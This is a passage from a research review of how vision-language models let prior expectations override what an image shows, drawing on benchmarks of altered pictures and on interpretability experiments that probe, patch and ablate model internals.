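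The vision-language models did well by the standard measure. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best conventional recogniser. But the models corrected some of the typists' mistakes and kept others. Qwen 3.6 changed the misspelled "avejas" to a proper word but left "permamentes" as it was. DocTR misread some characters but did not appear to correct spelling.

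The models also changed people's names and swapped one country for another, mostly where the page was clearly legible. In lists of names, some models added names that were not on the page. Where part of the page was unreadable, most models wrote plausible words, although the instruction was to mark such text as illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same part, so the words almost certainly did not come from the image.

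These examples are less conclusive than the altered pictures. Gardella and colleagues picked them out by reading the transcriptions and do not give a rate for each kind of mistake. On a smudged page, the correct spelling may also be the best guess, as it would be for a person. The replaced names are harder to explain as reasonable guesses, but there is no obvious usual name to expect in their place. The researchers attribute the replacements to the models' expectations about which names are likely. Checking whether the substituted names are more common than the originals would help test this.

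In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, Liang and Zhang (2025) asked models to find misspellings in real images of Chinese and English text, such as signs. GPT-4o flagged 48.1% of the images that contained an error and almost never flagged one that did not. Claude Sonnet 4 caught more, 67.8%, but 30% of the images it flagged had no error. A model can miss an error because it reads the expected word, such as "quiet" where the image says "quite", or because it reads the word correctly and overlooks the problem. The scores do not separate these two causes.

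A test could separate them by showing a model the same sentence twice in equally sharp type, once with the expected word and once with an altered one, and asking only for a transcription. Neither Gardella and colleagues nor Liang and Zhang did this. Their results make it plausible that an agent would overlook a typing error in a form it had just filled in, but this is an inference, because they tested documents and signs rather than screens.

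### Colours and sizes, where the image wins

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built the Visual CounterFact dataset for *Pixels Versus Priors*. For one set of images, they recoloured photographs of everyday objects, turning a strawberry blue, for example. They chose colours clearly different from the usual one and kept the texture and shading. For a second set, they resized objects so that, for instance, a fly was larger than a strawberry.

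Three models with about seven billion parameters each named the altered colour correctly 82% to 84% of the time when asked questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" Their scores were at most 4.2 points lower than on the ordinary photographs, and most of their mistakes were between similar shades, such as gold and orange. On the resized objects they were right 82% to 94% of the time, but they only had to choose which of two objects was larger.

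Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) repeated the colour test in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, using 469 of these pictures and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. Every model identified the colour shown about 86% of the time or more.

When the question called for general knowledge, the same models made the opposite error and often answered from the image. Shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, they gave the usual colour only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time and often answered "blue". They were right in more than 90% of cases with an ordinary photograph, but the photograph shows the answer, so this is weak evidence that they knew it. Golovanevsky and colleagues found the same problem with size. When the pictures reversed the objects' usual sizes, Qwen2-VL correctly stated which object is normally larger only 23% of the time.

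The models rely on the image for colour even when they should not, so a general preference for memory over the image cannot explain these results.

### Why colours come out right and legs do not

VLMBias and the colour test by Lietzow and colleagues both included Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The model gave the correct number of legs for fewer than 1% of the altered animals but named the altered colours with at least about 86% accuracy, so the gap between colours and legs does not come from testing different models. The wording cannot explain the gap either, since both questions are neutral and ask about "this" animal or object.

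Wording does affect answers in other ways. Changing "this strawberry" to "a strawberry usually" moved many answers from the colour shown to the usual one, even though the picture stayed the same. Chen, Hu and Luo removed the picture and varied the wording of yes/no questions. They counted a model as preferring the usual fact only if it did so whichever claim came first. Qwen3-VL-32B met that standard on 57.4% of items when asked whether "five rather than six" was right, but on only 24.3% when asked whether choosing "six" was incorrect because "five" was correct. The same change lowered LLaVA-1.6-34B's figure from 46.5% to zero. A preference measured with one yes/no wording may therefore reflect that wording more than what the model expects about fingers.

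The size of the altered detail is another possible explanation, but the evidence is partial. A new colour covers the whole strawberry, which stands on a plain white background, while an extra leg takes up a small part of the picture. But the floating chair and the upside-down house are also large, and models still get such pictures wrong. In a separate PriVE-Bench test, enlarging the altered part hardly changed average accuracy. Small details probably make the failure more likely but aren't necessary for it.

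The scattered wrong answers in CDH-Bench suggest that having to find and count parts adds errors. But models also answer from expectation when they don't have to count, since they gave the usual answer more often on attributes than on counts. Only a quarter of those attribute pairs concern colour. The others concern material, temperature, physical state, and whether something glows or is transparent, which a model often has to infer from several cues. A cleaner test would alter both the colour and the number of legs of the same dog and ask about each in turn.

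The strength of the expectation doesn't seem to fully explain why models report altered colours more reliably than altered numbers of legs. In CounterCount, models gave the usual answer far more often for insects' legs than for houses' chimneys, which fits the idea that stronger expectations cause more errors. But people expect strawberries to be red about as firmly as they expect dogs to have four legs, and the models still report that a blue strawberry is blue. One possible explanation is that colour varies a lot in training pictures. Cars, shirts and flowers come in many colours, and captions often mention them, so a model has to use the image to get colours right. Dogs almost always have four legs, so a model can usually get the number right without using the image. This is conjecture, as none of these studies measured how often each property varies in the training data.

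## Experiments on what triggers the usual answer

Comparing pictures with altered colours to pictures with altered legs can suggest explanations, but the pictures differ in too many ways to settle on one. More direct experiments keep the altered detail the same and change something else, such as the rest of the picture, the wording of the question, the amount of reasoning, the tools or the examples in the prompt.

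### Hiding the rest of the picture

If a model answers "four" because it has recognized a dog, hiding the rest of the dog and leaving its legs visible should help the model count them. Vo and colleagues tested this by removing what they call the background from their altered pictures. For the animals and logos, they used a program that finds an object's outline and cuts the object out. For the other groups, they used code to remove the surroundings or make them look very different.

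The average accuracy of the five main models rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12%. Other wrong answers rose by about 19.5 points, which is why the bias rate fell almost twice as much as accuracy rose. For o4-mini, other wrong answers rose by nearly 33 points and accuracy by only 12.29.

Recognizing the subject therefore seems to cause many of the usual answers, but models often still can't count the parts when the subject is hidden. The clearest example is LLaVA-OneVision-S, which answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal in the uncropped pictures. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the legs, that share fell to 78.30%, but the model's accuracy at telling four legs from five also fell, by almost 8 points to 41.95%.

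Alzahrani and colleagues ran a milder version of the experiment. They kept the parts to be counted sharp but heavily blurred everything else, including the rest of the subject. Across 16 models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points.

A likely reason this effect is so much smaller is that more of the subject remained recognizable. A blurred parrot keeps its colours and rough outline, and as Alzahrani and colleagues point out, a sharp leg or feather can reveal that the subject is a bird. In VLMBias, removing the background apparently removed much of the animal too, since the paper describes a similar test as a crop to the lower half of the picture. The higher starting bias rate in VLMBias doesn't explain the difference, because removing the background cut that rate by more than half, while blurring cut CounterCount's by about an eighth.

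The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of images. VLMBias's average includes game boards, illusions and patterned grids, where the surroundings supply the expected answer or make the relevant part hard to find. Cropping a picture to a car badge may also make the badge fill more of the picture. Size alone probably contributed little, because enlarging whole pictures from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised accuracy by only 2.85 points. But enlarging the whole picture doesn't make a badge easier to find, and neither benchmark compares cropping with blurring on the same pictures.

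### Naming the subject

Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", in a strip above each picture. Accuracy fell for all five models, by an average of 4.49 points. The losses ranged from 2.67 points for GPT-4.1 to 6.56 for o4-mini.

They then put the name in the question instead, so that "the left shoe" became "the left Nike shoe". Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell by 2.41 points and o4-mini's by 7.09. By far the largest drop was on chess pieces, where o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44.10% to 15.62% and its bias rate rose from 54.17% to 84.38%. The name made no difference to accuracy on the animals, but both models were already getting almost all of those questions wrong.

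Alzahrani and colleagues did the reverse, replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". They found almost no change in accuracy or bias. Here the results could have changed in either direction, since the models normally answered about half of the questions correctly.

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the knowledge must come from the vision side and not from language alone. Their result supports a narrower claim, that a model can fall back on the usual number when it sees the parrot, without reading its name. The model may still have learned from text how many legs a parrot has.

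The results are compatible. Removing the name takes away little information if the picture already identifies the subject, while adding it may lead a model to recall a number instead of counting. That would fit o4-mini's chess results, since it often counted correctly without the name but mostly gave the number for a standard starting position when the name was included. The printed labels are weaker evidence than the reworded questions because any extra text above a picture might distract a model. A fair comparison would need labels with irrelevant words.

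A computer-use agent's input usually includes such names, both in the user's instruction and in window titles. These names may strengthen the agent's expectations too, but these experiments did not include screens.

### Warnings and instructions

If a model relies on its prior because altered pictures are rare, telling it that they are common should help. Alzahrani and colleagues added a warning that began "Some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic" and told the model to count only what it saw. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. The warning had little effect on ordinary pictures. People given the same warning scored 97.8%, about the same as they scored without it.

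By Bayes' rule, the warning should greatly reduce the odds in favour of the usual number. But it closed less than a tenth of the gap between models and people, so the models either made little use of it or could not read the pictures well enough to benefit.

Vo and colleagues found that instructions helped even less. Telling the models not to rely on prior knowledge raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70 points. For the animals, they also asked the models to locate each leg and count the legs one by one, which raised accuracy by less than a point, to 2.80%. A model can appear to follow this instruction by listing the usual four legs, without using the image any more than before.

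### Reasoning for longer

In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues let the four models use up to 16,384 tokens in the reasoning runs. Reasoning brought a gain of 3.8 points with answer options and 4.6 without. The bias rate fell by 3.2 points with options and 4.1 without. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models sampled their answers at random in the reasoning runs but always chose the most probable token in the others. The larger gains of Qwen3-VL's reasoning versions in CDH-Bench are even harder to attribute to reasoning alone, because those versions were also trained differently from the ordinary ones.

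Vo and colleagues instead grouped the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 by the number of reasoning tokens used. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the token count increased and then declined, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. The bias rate kept falling, so other wrong answers must have replaced the usual ones in the longest runs. On 36.1% of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens.

The models chose how long to reason, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning harms accuracy. They may have reasoned longest about the hardest questions, in which case accuracy would fall with length even if the extra reasoning helped. The types of question may also vary with length. In a related run with tools, o4-mini spent an average of about 2 seconds on illusions and more than 16 on chess or grid questions. Testing whether too much reasoning is harmful would require running the same questions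 with different reasoning limits.

### Tools the model can choose

Some models can run code to crop or enlarge part of a picture before answering. Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini without tools to o4-mini in the ChatGPT interface, where it could use Python. On the largest version of each picture, accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%, a gain of 1.9 points. (The paper also mentions a gain of 4.83 points, but that figure compares the tool run with results for all three picture sizes.)

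One reason for the small gain is that o4-mini used its tools on only 29.66% of the questions. It was right 51.59% of the time when it did use them, but using them more often might not help as much as this figure suggests, because o4-mini decided when to use them and may have chosen questions on which it would have done well anyway. The model did poorly on the animal questions even though it used tools on 39.56% of them, more often than average. It answered only 8.33% of them correctly and gave the usual number in 79.17% of these cases.

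Models trained to mark what they count did much better on the animals. Moondream-2B outputs the coordinates of each object, and the researchers took the number of points as its answer. It answered correctly for 74.36% of the altered animals, though it is far smaller than the commercial models. Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B can also point to objects but don't always do so. When they did, Molmo-7B-D was correct for 82.78% of the animals and Molmo-72B for 90.11%.

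Changing the question's wording gives better evidence that pointing helps, because the researchers controlled that change. When they told the Molmo models to count something instead of asking how many there were, the models' rate of pointing rose from 38.87% to 63.18%, and their accuracy rose from 29.49% to 45.29%. The same change raised accuracy by only 1.20 points for the five main models.

Pointing doesn't work on every kind of picture, however. Moondream-2B got none of the patterned grids right and only 1.79% of the game boards. On the grids, a model has to find one particular cell before it counts, and the lines of a board are harder than legs to mark with points. Moondream-2B's success on animals shows that many of those pictures are detailed enough for a small model to count the legs, so unclear pictures alone don't explain why the commercial models failed on them.

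### Crops and zooms supplied in advance

In PriVE-Tools, the second half of *Seeing What Is Actually There*, the researchers prepared the views themselves and gave them to the model with the same question as before, so the model didn't have to choose when to use its tools. A crop enlarges the relevant region, and a zoom panel shows the enlarged region alongside the full picture. Other views draw a box or an outline around the relevant part. None contain labels or arrows that reveal the answer.

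The table shows how crops and zoom panels changed the results on altered pictures, in percentage points, averaged over the five domains.

| Models | Crop: correct answers | Crop: usual answers | Zoom: correct answers | Zoom: usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.3 | −6.9 | +8.0 | −7.5 |
| Six open models | −3.6 | +2.6 | −3.0 | +1.1 |
| All eight | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

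Both commercial models improved, while the open ones mostly got worse, a split not visible in the average. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, 11.8 points with a zoom panel. InternVL3.5-38B gave fewer usual answers when it received a crop, but its accuracy fell by 5.7 points because it gave more unclear and off-target answers. The test included only two commercial models, so the split may reflect general ability or how these particular models handle several views at once.

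The kind of question also matters. Crops raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on common objects, where the changed feature is often local, such as a colour. On counting, every method lowered accuracy, and zoom panels lowered it least, by 3.1 points. On the medical scans, zoom panels raised accuracy by 5.3 points and cut usual answers by 10.5 points, and a rise in unclear answers made up much of the difference.

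Boxes produced a similar split, raising accuracy by 5.5 points for the commercial models and lowering it by 6.1 points for the open ones. Those averages are less reliable because the researchers did not finish testing boxes on the open models in two of the domains.

These results seem to conflict with the large gain from removing the background in VLMBias, but a zoom panel keeps the full picture in view, so the model can still recognize the subject. If recognition triggers the usual answer, hiding the subject should help more than enlarging the altered part, and it did in these experiments. They are only loosely comparable, though, because they used different models, pictures and prompts.

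The researchers also knew which region they had altered, so they could crop to it more reliably than an agent could. An agent would first have to single out part of the picture to check, and little would prompt it to do so if its model predicts nothing unusual there.

### Examples in the prompt

Putting solved examples in the prompt, called in-context learning, can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Vo and colleagues tested this on two models by showing each an animal with four legs and one with five, both labelled with the correct number. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, while o4-mini's rose from 0.18% to 1.84%. Vo and colleagues say that the examples did not help, but their results support that conclusion only for o4-mini. Some of o4-mini's replies included doubts about whether the labels were right.

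The researchers then added stronger assurances about the labels and a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1 answered 60.81% of the questions correctly. Always answering "five", as in the example, would have scored about 75% without any counting, because 68 of the 91 animals are mammals with five legs. With the same hint, o4-mini gave the usual number 13.04% of the time and the right number only 8.30% of the time. Nearly 79% of its answers were other wrong numbers. The hint evidently steered o4-mini away from the usual number, but the model still could not find the right one.

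In a larger study, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that examples can help a great deal. They used up to 32 examples on five tasks: counting animals' legs, naming animals' colours, naming the shapes of traffic signs, judging which way an object faces and judging where one object is relative to another. Their main test had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered or unusual ones. Where they could, they included each possible answer equally often among the examples and mixed ordinary pictures with unusual ones.

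With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points of accuracy on the unusual pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. Qwen3-VL 32B gained 15.1 points on the unusual pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. Five models of roughly 30 billion parameters, each from a different family, gained between 9.7 points (Qwen3-VL 32B) and 30.3 points (Qwen3.5 27B) over the whole test.

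The leg-counting results come closest to a direct comparison between the two studies.

| Study | Model | Number of examples | Change on altered pictures (points) | Change on ordinary pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | o4-mini | 2 | +1.7 | not reported |
| Vo and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 2 | +15.8 | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 4B | 16 | +11.0 | −5.7 |
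| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 8B | 16 | +8.6 | 0.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 32B | 16 | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 235B | 16 | +29.4 | −6.3 |

Only o4-mini gained almost nothing. The number of examples can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4.1 received just as few. o4-mini's reasoning before it answers may contribute, since it can lead the model to reject an example, but one reasoning model is too few to tell.

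Small models also seem to use examples differently. Wang and colleagues found that shuffling the examples' labels had little effect on these models, which suggests that they picked up the form of the task but made little use of what each example showed. Examples lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy by 11.5 points on questions about which way an object faces in unusual pictures.

Part of the gain has a simpler explanation. A prompt full of odd animals, much like a warning, can lead the model to expect more of them, and by Bayes' rule it should then need less visual evidence to report one. This fits the loss of 6 or 7 points on ordinary leg counts in the larger models, which may have started to see extra or missing legs on normal animals. But the larger models also improved on the colour and shape tasks, where expecting something odd isn't enough to identify which odd colour or shape is in the picture,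 so they must have been using the image more.

Examples did not make up for poor counting. The gain from them shrank for animals with four or five legs, even though the picture still contradicted the usual number. Wang and colleagues also tested pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual answer. The examples raised accuracy for some numbers but lowered it for others, such as 10 and 15.

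### Blocking the parts that identify the subject

Wang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the image that produce the usual answer. They used methods that translate a model's internal representation of each image token into words. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some tokens came out as "peacock", which points to the usual answer of two legs. Others came out as "leg", which points to the correct answer of three.

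With 16 examples in the prompt, two Qwen3-VL and two Gemma-4 models attended less to the "peacock" tokens and more to the "leg" tokens when answering. A shift in attention can accompany better answers without causing them, so the researchers also ran a test without examples in which they blocked the tokens that identified the subject. As a control, they blocked the same number of other image tokens, chosen at random.

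Blocking the identifying tokens raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy by 14.2 points on leg counting, 15.0 on colours and 6.2 on shapes. Gemma-4 31B gained 17.9, 9.2 and 3.2 points on the same tasks. In both models, blocking these tokens worked better than random blocking on all five tasks. The counting gains are much larger than the 4.3 points from blurring in CounterCount, perhaps because blurring removes what the researchers expected the model to recognize rather than what it did recognize.

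The random control left out every token that the researchers had linked to either answer, so it may have blocked mostly lawn and sky. The test therefore can't fully separate the effect of hiding the meaning "peacock" from that of hiding a large part of the bird's body. Either way, the models counted better when they had access to less of the subject, as they did when Vo and colleagues removed it from the picture. Questions about direction and position have no single usual answer, so for those the researchers blocked the tokens that named the object instead, which makes the results weaker evidence about the prior.

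## Evidence from inside the models

When a vision-language model says a five-legged dog has four legs, its image encoder may have lost the fifth leg, or its language model may have received information about the leg and answered "four" anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, but with open models they can also record and change the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer.

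The language model is a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's state. Small units called attention heads do part of this updating. Each head assigns its own attention weights and copies information from the tokens it weights most. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds of one against the other.

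### Does the detail reach the language model?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict, for example, how many legs an animal in a picture has. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, the numbers must carry information about the legs, because they are its only input.

Vo and colleagues report that probing the image encoders gave 95.26% accuracy on leg counting, but LLaVA-OneVision-S did no better than chance at telling four legs from five. This suggests that much of the failure on animals happens after the encoder.

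A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model can use it. The probe is trained on labelled examples of one task, while the language model has to handle every question about every picture with a single set of weights. The language model's training may never have taught it to read leg counts from the numbers the probe uses.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) describes classifiers that seemed to detect a model's counting errors from the encoder's output. They had probably learned to recognize crowded pictures, on which models make more errors. Similarly, a probe for extra legs could in principle detect traces of image editing instead of the legs.

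Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, reduced that risk by training their probes on ordinary photographs before applying them to altered pictures from VLMBias. They probed the state of the prompt's last token at every layer. When the model wrongly gave the usual number, a probe at some middle layer had put more than 50% probability on the correct one in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 62.5% for the 7B version. In later layers, the usual number overtook the correct one.

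These percentages may be somewhat too high. A case counted if any one of several layers passed the threshold, which makes accidental hits more likely. The probes were also non-linear, so they may have computed a number that the model itself had not. In the remaining errors, which made up half of the smaller model's errors, the probes detected no strong sign of the correct number, so the detail may have been lost.

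Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on altered pictures, adjusting only its language model. Accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. The model may have memorized some answers, because the training data contained 30 slightly varied copies of each picture from the same benchmark. The increase therefore does not show that the encoder's output was good enough for most of the pictures analysed.

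*RepProbe* (2026) makes a fairer comparison between probe and model. It uses video clips of repeated actions and a linear probe that reads the last token's state just before the model answers. The model's own output stage is also a linear operation on that state, apart from a rescaling step, so the probe has no extra computing power. The probe's counts were still far more accurate than the model's answers, which clustered on a few numbers whatever the true count was. A repeated action has no obvious usual number, so a model can evidently give a wrong count when its internal state encodes the right one, even without a strong prior about the subject.

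Colours are easier than counts to detect inside the models. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used the recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact to train linear probes on ten models. A tenth of the way through the layers, the probes already scored above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues also cite *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that visual detail can survive inside a model without guiding its answer.

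To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with a model that counted up to 49 plain black stones without error. When the researchers replaced the encoder's output for three stones with background noise, the model's answer fell by three. When they replaced the output for five stones, the answer fell by five 73.25% of the time. So a model can count from its encoder's output when it has learned the task and the picture doesn't suggest a usual number.

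### Attention to the parts being counted

A detail that reaches the language model can still have little influence if the attention heads give it little weight. Alzahrani and colleagues used altered pictures and measured the attention from the last token, which produces the answer, to the image patches covering the parts to be counted. They averaged over heads and layers and adjusted for the number of patches. These patches received 35.2% more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and the difference for Gemma-3-4B was 19.6%.

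The extra attention may not have caused the correct answers. A conspicuous second tail could both attract attention and be easier to count. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore raised the attention themselves. A head first gives every token a score, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get weights that sum to one. Before that step, the researchers changed the scores of the patches covering the counted parts:

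new score = old score + log α

Adding log α to an attention score multiplies the exponentiated score by α. In an invented example, a head puts 10% of its attention on the legs, 30% on the rest of the picture and 60% on the text. With α = 3, the legs' 10 becomes 30 and the total becomes 30 + 30 + 60 = 120, so the legs get 25% of the attention. If the researchers also mask the rest of the picture, the total is 90 and the legs get 33%.

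Alzahrani and colleagues applied this to the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that already picked out the right region best. They tried each group with an α of 2 and 3, with and without masking, for 12 settings in total. With the best setting for each of 14 open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.0. The gains ranged from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers call these figures an upper bound, because they chose each setting by its result. The best of 12 settings would probably show some gain even if none had a real effect.

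The gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the evidence is partly available but underused, and that the change gives the model no new information. The second claim is not quite right, since the method relied on hand-drawn boxes marking the altered parts. Most errors remained even with these boxes.

Too little attention to the counted parts therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of most errors, at least not a shortage that doubling or tripling the attention in a few heads can fix. The weight on a patch determines how strongly a head copies from it, but not what it copies. If a head extracts only the fact that a patch contains a dog's leg, more weight will strengthen that signal without supplying the number five. Wang and colleagues got much larger gains on leg counting by blocking the tokens that identified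 the animal. The models and pictures differ, but weakening the cues to the animal's identity seems to help more than increasing attention to its legs.

### Swapping states between two pictures

Activation patching tests for causes more directly. Researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy an internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied state contained something that affects the answer.

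Zhou and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL 3B on 197 pairs of pictures from VLMBias. The model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. For each pair, they ran the model on the ordinary picture and replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state from the altered picture. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the altered picture's count relative to that of the usual count.

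The swap had almost no effect in the middle layers. The average shift was 0.067 after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 after the final layer. The increase at layer 27 came almost entirely from that layer's attention heads.

A swap after the final layer reproduces the model's scores for the altered picture, so 0.301 is the whole average effect of the alteration on the answer. Because logits are logarithms, the alteration changes the odds by a factor of e^0.301, or about 1.35. If the odds were 100 to 1 for the usual number with the ordinary picture, they would still be about 74 to 1 with the altered one. By Bayes' rule, a clearly visible extra leg should shift the odds far more than that. A shift this small is about what one would expect from a very murky picture.

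Zhou and colleagues conclude that the middle layers contain the right number but that it has little influence until the late layers. Results from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest another explanation for the lack of effect in the middle layers. In their colour experiments, replacing only the last token's state partway through the network changed the answer from the altered colour to the usual one in 0–1% of cases, while replacing the states of all tokens did so in 60–84%. In most models, the image tokens alone accounted for nearly all of this effect and the text tokens for almost none.

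At that depth, the colour information the model uses to answer is still in the image tokens, so a swap at the last token doesn't change it. The same may be true of counts. If so, the later layers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment would have taken the count from the ordinary picture's image tokens and undone the swap. A jump caused by attention at layer 27 fits this account, since the last token collects information from the picture through attention.

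Nooralahzadeh and colleagues regard their patching as causal support for the idea that models perceive the colour but then choose the wrong answer. The support is weak, because they copied states from a run on a yellow banana into a run on a blue one. The inserted states depict a yellow banana, so an answer of "yellow" shows that the model follows its image tokens. It doesn't show how a prior could override tokens that depict blue. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that none of the 900 patched runs changed its answer from the usual colour to the altered one.

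The better evidence comes from comparing right and wrong answers. The distance between a model's states for the blue banana and its states for the yellow one was about the same whether the model favoured the altered colour or the usual one. Probes also did about equally well on both groups. If the wrong answers came from poor perception, the distance and the probes' accuracy should both have been lower for them.

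But the grouping is doubtful. The researchers compared the logits of the two colour words after the last layer, and by this measure InternVL2 favoured the altered colour in only 58% of cases. In a later experiment in the same paper, InternVL2 answered correctly for 83.6% of a held-out part of the same pictures before any intervention. For Qwen2-VL, the figures are 75% and 88.4%. Some of the supposed failures may therefore have been correct answers, in which case the two groups would look alike whatever caused the real errors. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

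In that later experiment, the researchers tried to correct the errors by steering, which meant adding the average difference between altered and ordinary pictures, or a more selective version of it, to every token's state. Steering at the best layer for each of three models, which was early in the network, raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points. For InternVL2, steering at the layer where the altered colour usually overtakes the usual one raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so knowing where the two answers separate did not help locate the best layer for correcting the error.

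Researchers also disagree about what happens to visual information in the late layers. Lietzow and colleagues cite *Visual Representations Inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) as finding that it degrades there. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the difference between the model's internal states for their two pictures kept increasing up to the last layer. The results may be compatible, because a larger overall difference between two states doesn't necessarily make the useful part, such as the colour, easier to extract.

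### How a model switches to the usual colour

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow and colleagues studied individual attention heads. They kept the altered picture the same and switched between the two questions of their colour test, one about the colour shown and the other about the usual colour, whereas the patching studies above compared two pictures.

They dropped two of the 469 pictures because the old and new colours overlapped. For each of the five models, they then kept only the pictures on which the model answered both questions correctly. This left 73 to 212 pictures per model.

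Next they patched the last token's state from the run about the colour shown into the run about the usual colour, and the other way round. A restoration score measures what fraction of the difference between the runs the patched state carries over. For example, suppose the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue" is 4 in one run and −4 in the other. If patching raises the second run's value from −4 to 0, it has covered half the distance, so the score is 0.5.

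In all five models, most of the shift happened in the second half of the network. States copied from the run about the colour shown changed half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than states copied in the opposite direction. Lietzow and colleagues take this as a first sign that the model defaults to the visible colour and needs further computation to produce the usual one.

They then patched each attention head separately and picked out those with unusually strong effects, 2.5–4.8% of all heads. Most were promoting heads, whose copied output moved the answer towards the one given in the run it was copied from. The rest were suppressing heads, which had the opposite effect.

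Patching shows that a component can change an answer. To test whether the answer depends on that component, the researchers used ablation, which means removing it. They set the output of all promoting heads to zero at the last token and counted how many answers changed to the competing colour. These heads were 1.6–3.8% of the total; the range of 2.5–4.8% also includes the suppressing heads.

| Model | Pictures kept | Promoting heads removed | Answers changed when asked for the usual colour (%) | Answers changed when asked for the colour shown (%) |
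|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without these heads, the models mostly answered "blue" to both questions. Removing the suppressing heads instead changed at most 19.2% of the answers about the usual colour. The effect is concentrated in fewer heads in some models than in others. Removing one head from PaliGemma 3B changed 58.7% of its answers about the usual colour, while removing any single head from Qwen2.5-VL 7B changed at most 9.4%.

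The influential heads seem to be of two kinds. A few late ones encode the colour word directly in their output, while most of the others affect the answer without containing it. When the question asks for the usual colour, the influential heads in the Qwen and LLaVA models shift attention from the picture to the text. In PaliGemma, they keep attending to the picture but extract different information from it.

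The way Lietzow and colleagues chose the heads may have produced part of the asymmetry. They looked for heads that respond to a change of question, and such heads may carry the instruction in the word "usually" more than any stored fact about strawberries. As a check, they repeated the search with the same question and a changed picture. Removing the heads found this way changed 1.8–40.6% of the answers about the colour shown, still well below the 68–96% in the main test.

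The full results of that check are more mixed. In the two Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, removing the new heads changed 9.0–40.6% of answers about the colour shown but only 0.5–3.8% of answers about the usual colour, the reverse of the main result. Only the two PaliGemma models kept the original pattern. Answers from the image were still harder to disrupt overall, but in three of the five models they also depended on particular heads.

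A second dataset, drawn from the WHOOPS! collection of odd pictures, supports the claim that the heads are not specific to colour. It includes a cube-shaped watermelon and a snowplow clearing sand. Repeating the search on these pictures found most of the same promoting heads, such as 19 of 21 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Ablation changed 38.1–59.3% of answers about what is usual and 3.7–14.3% of answers about what the picture shows. These figures come from only 17 to 33 pictures per model, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

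### Whether the image or the prior is the default

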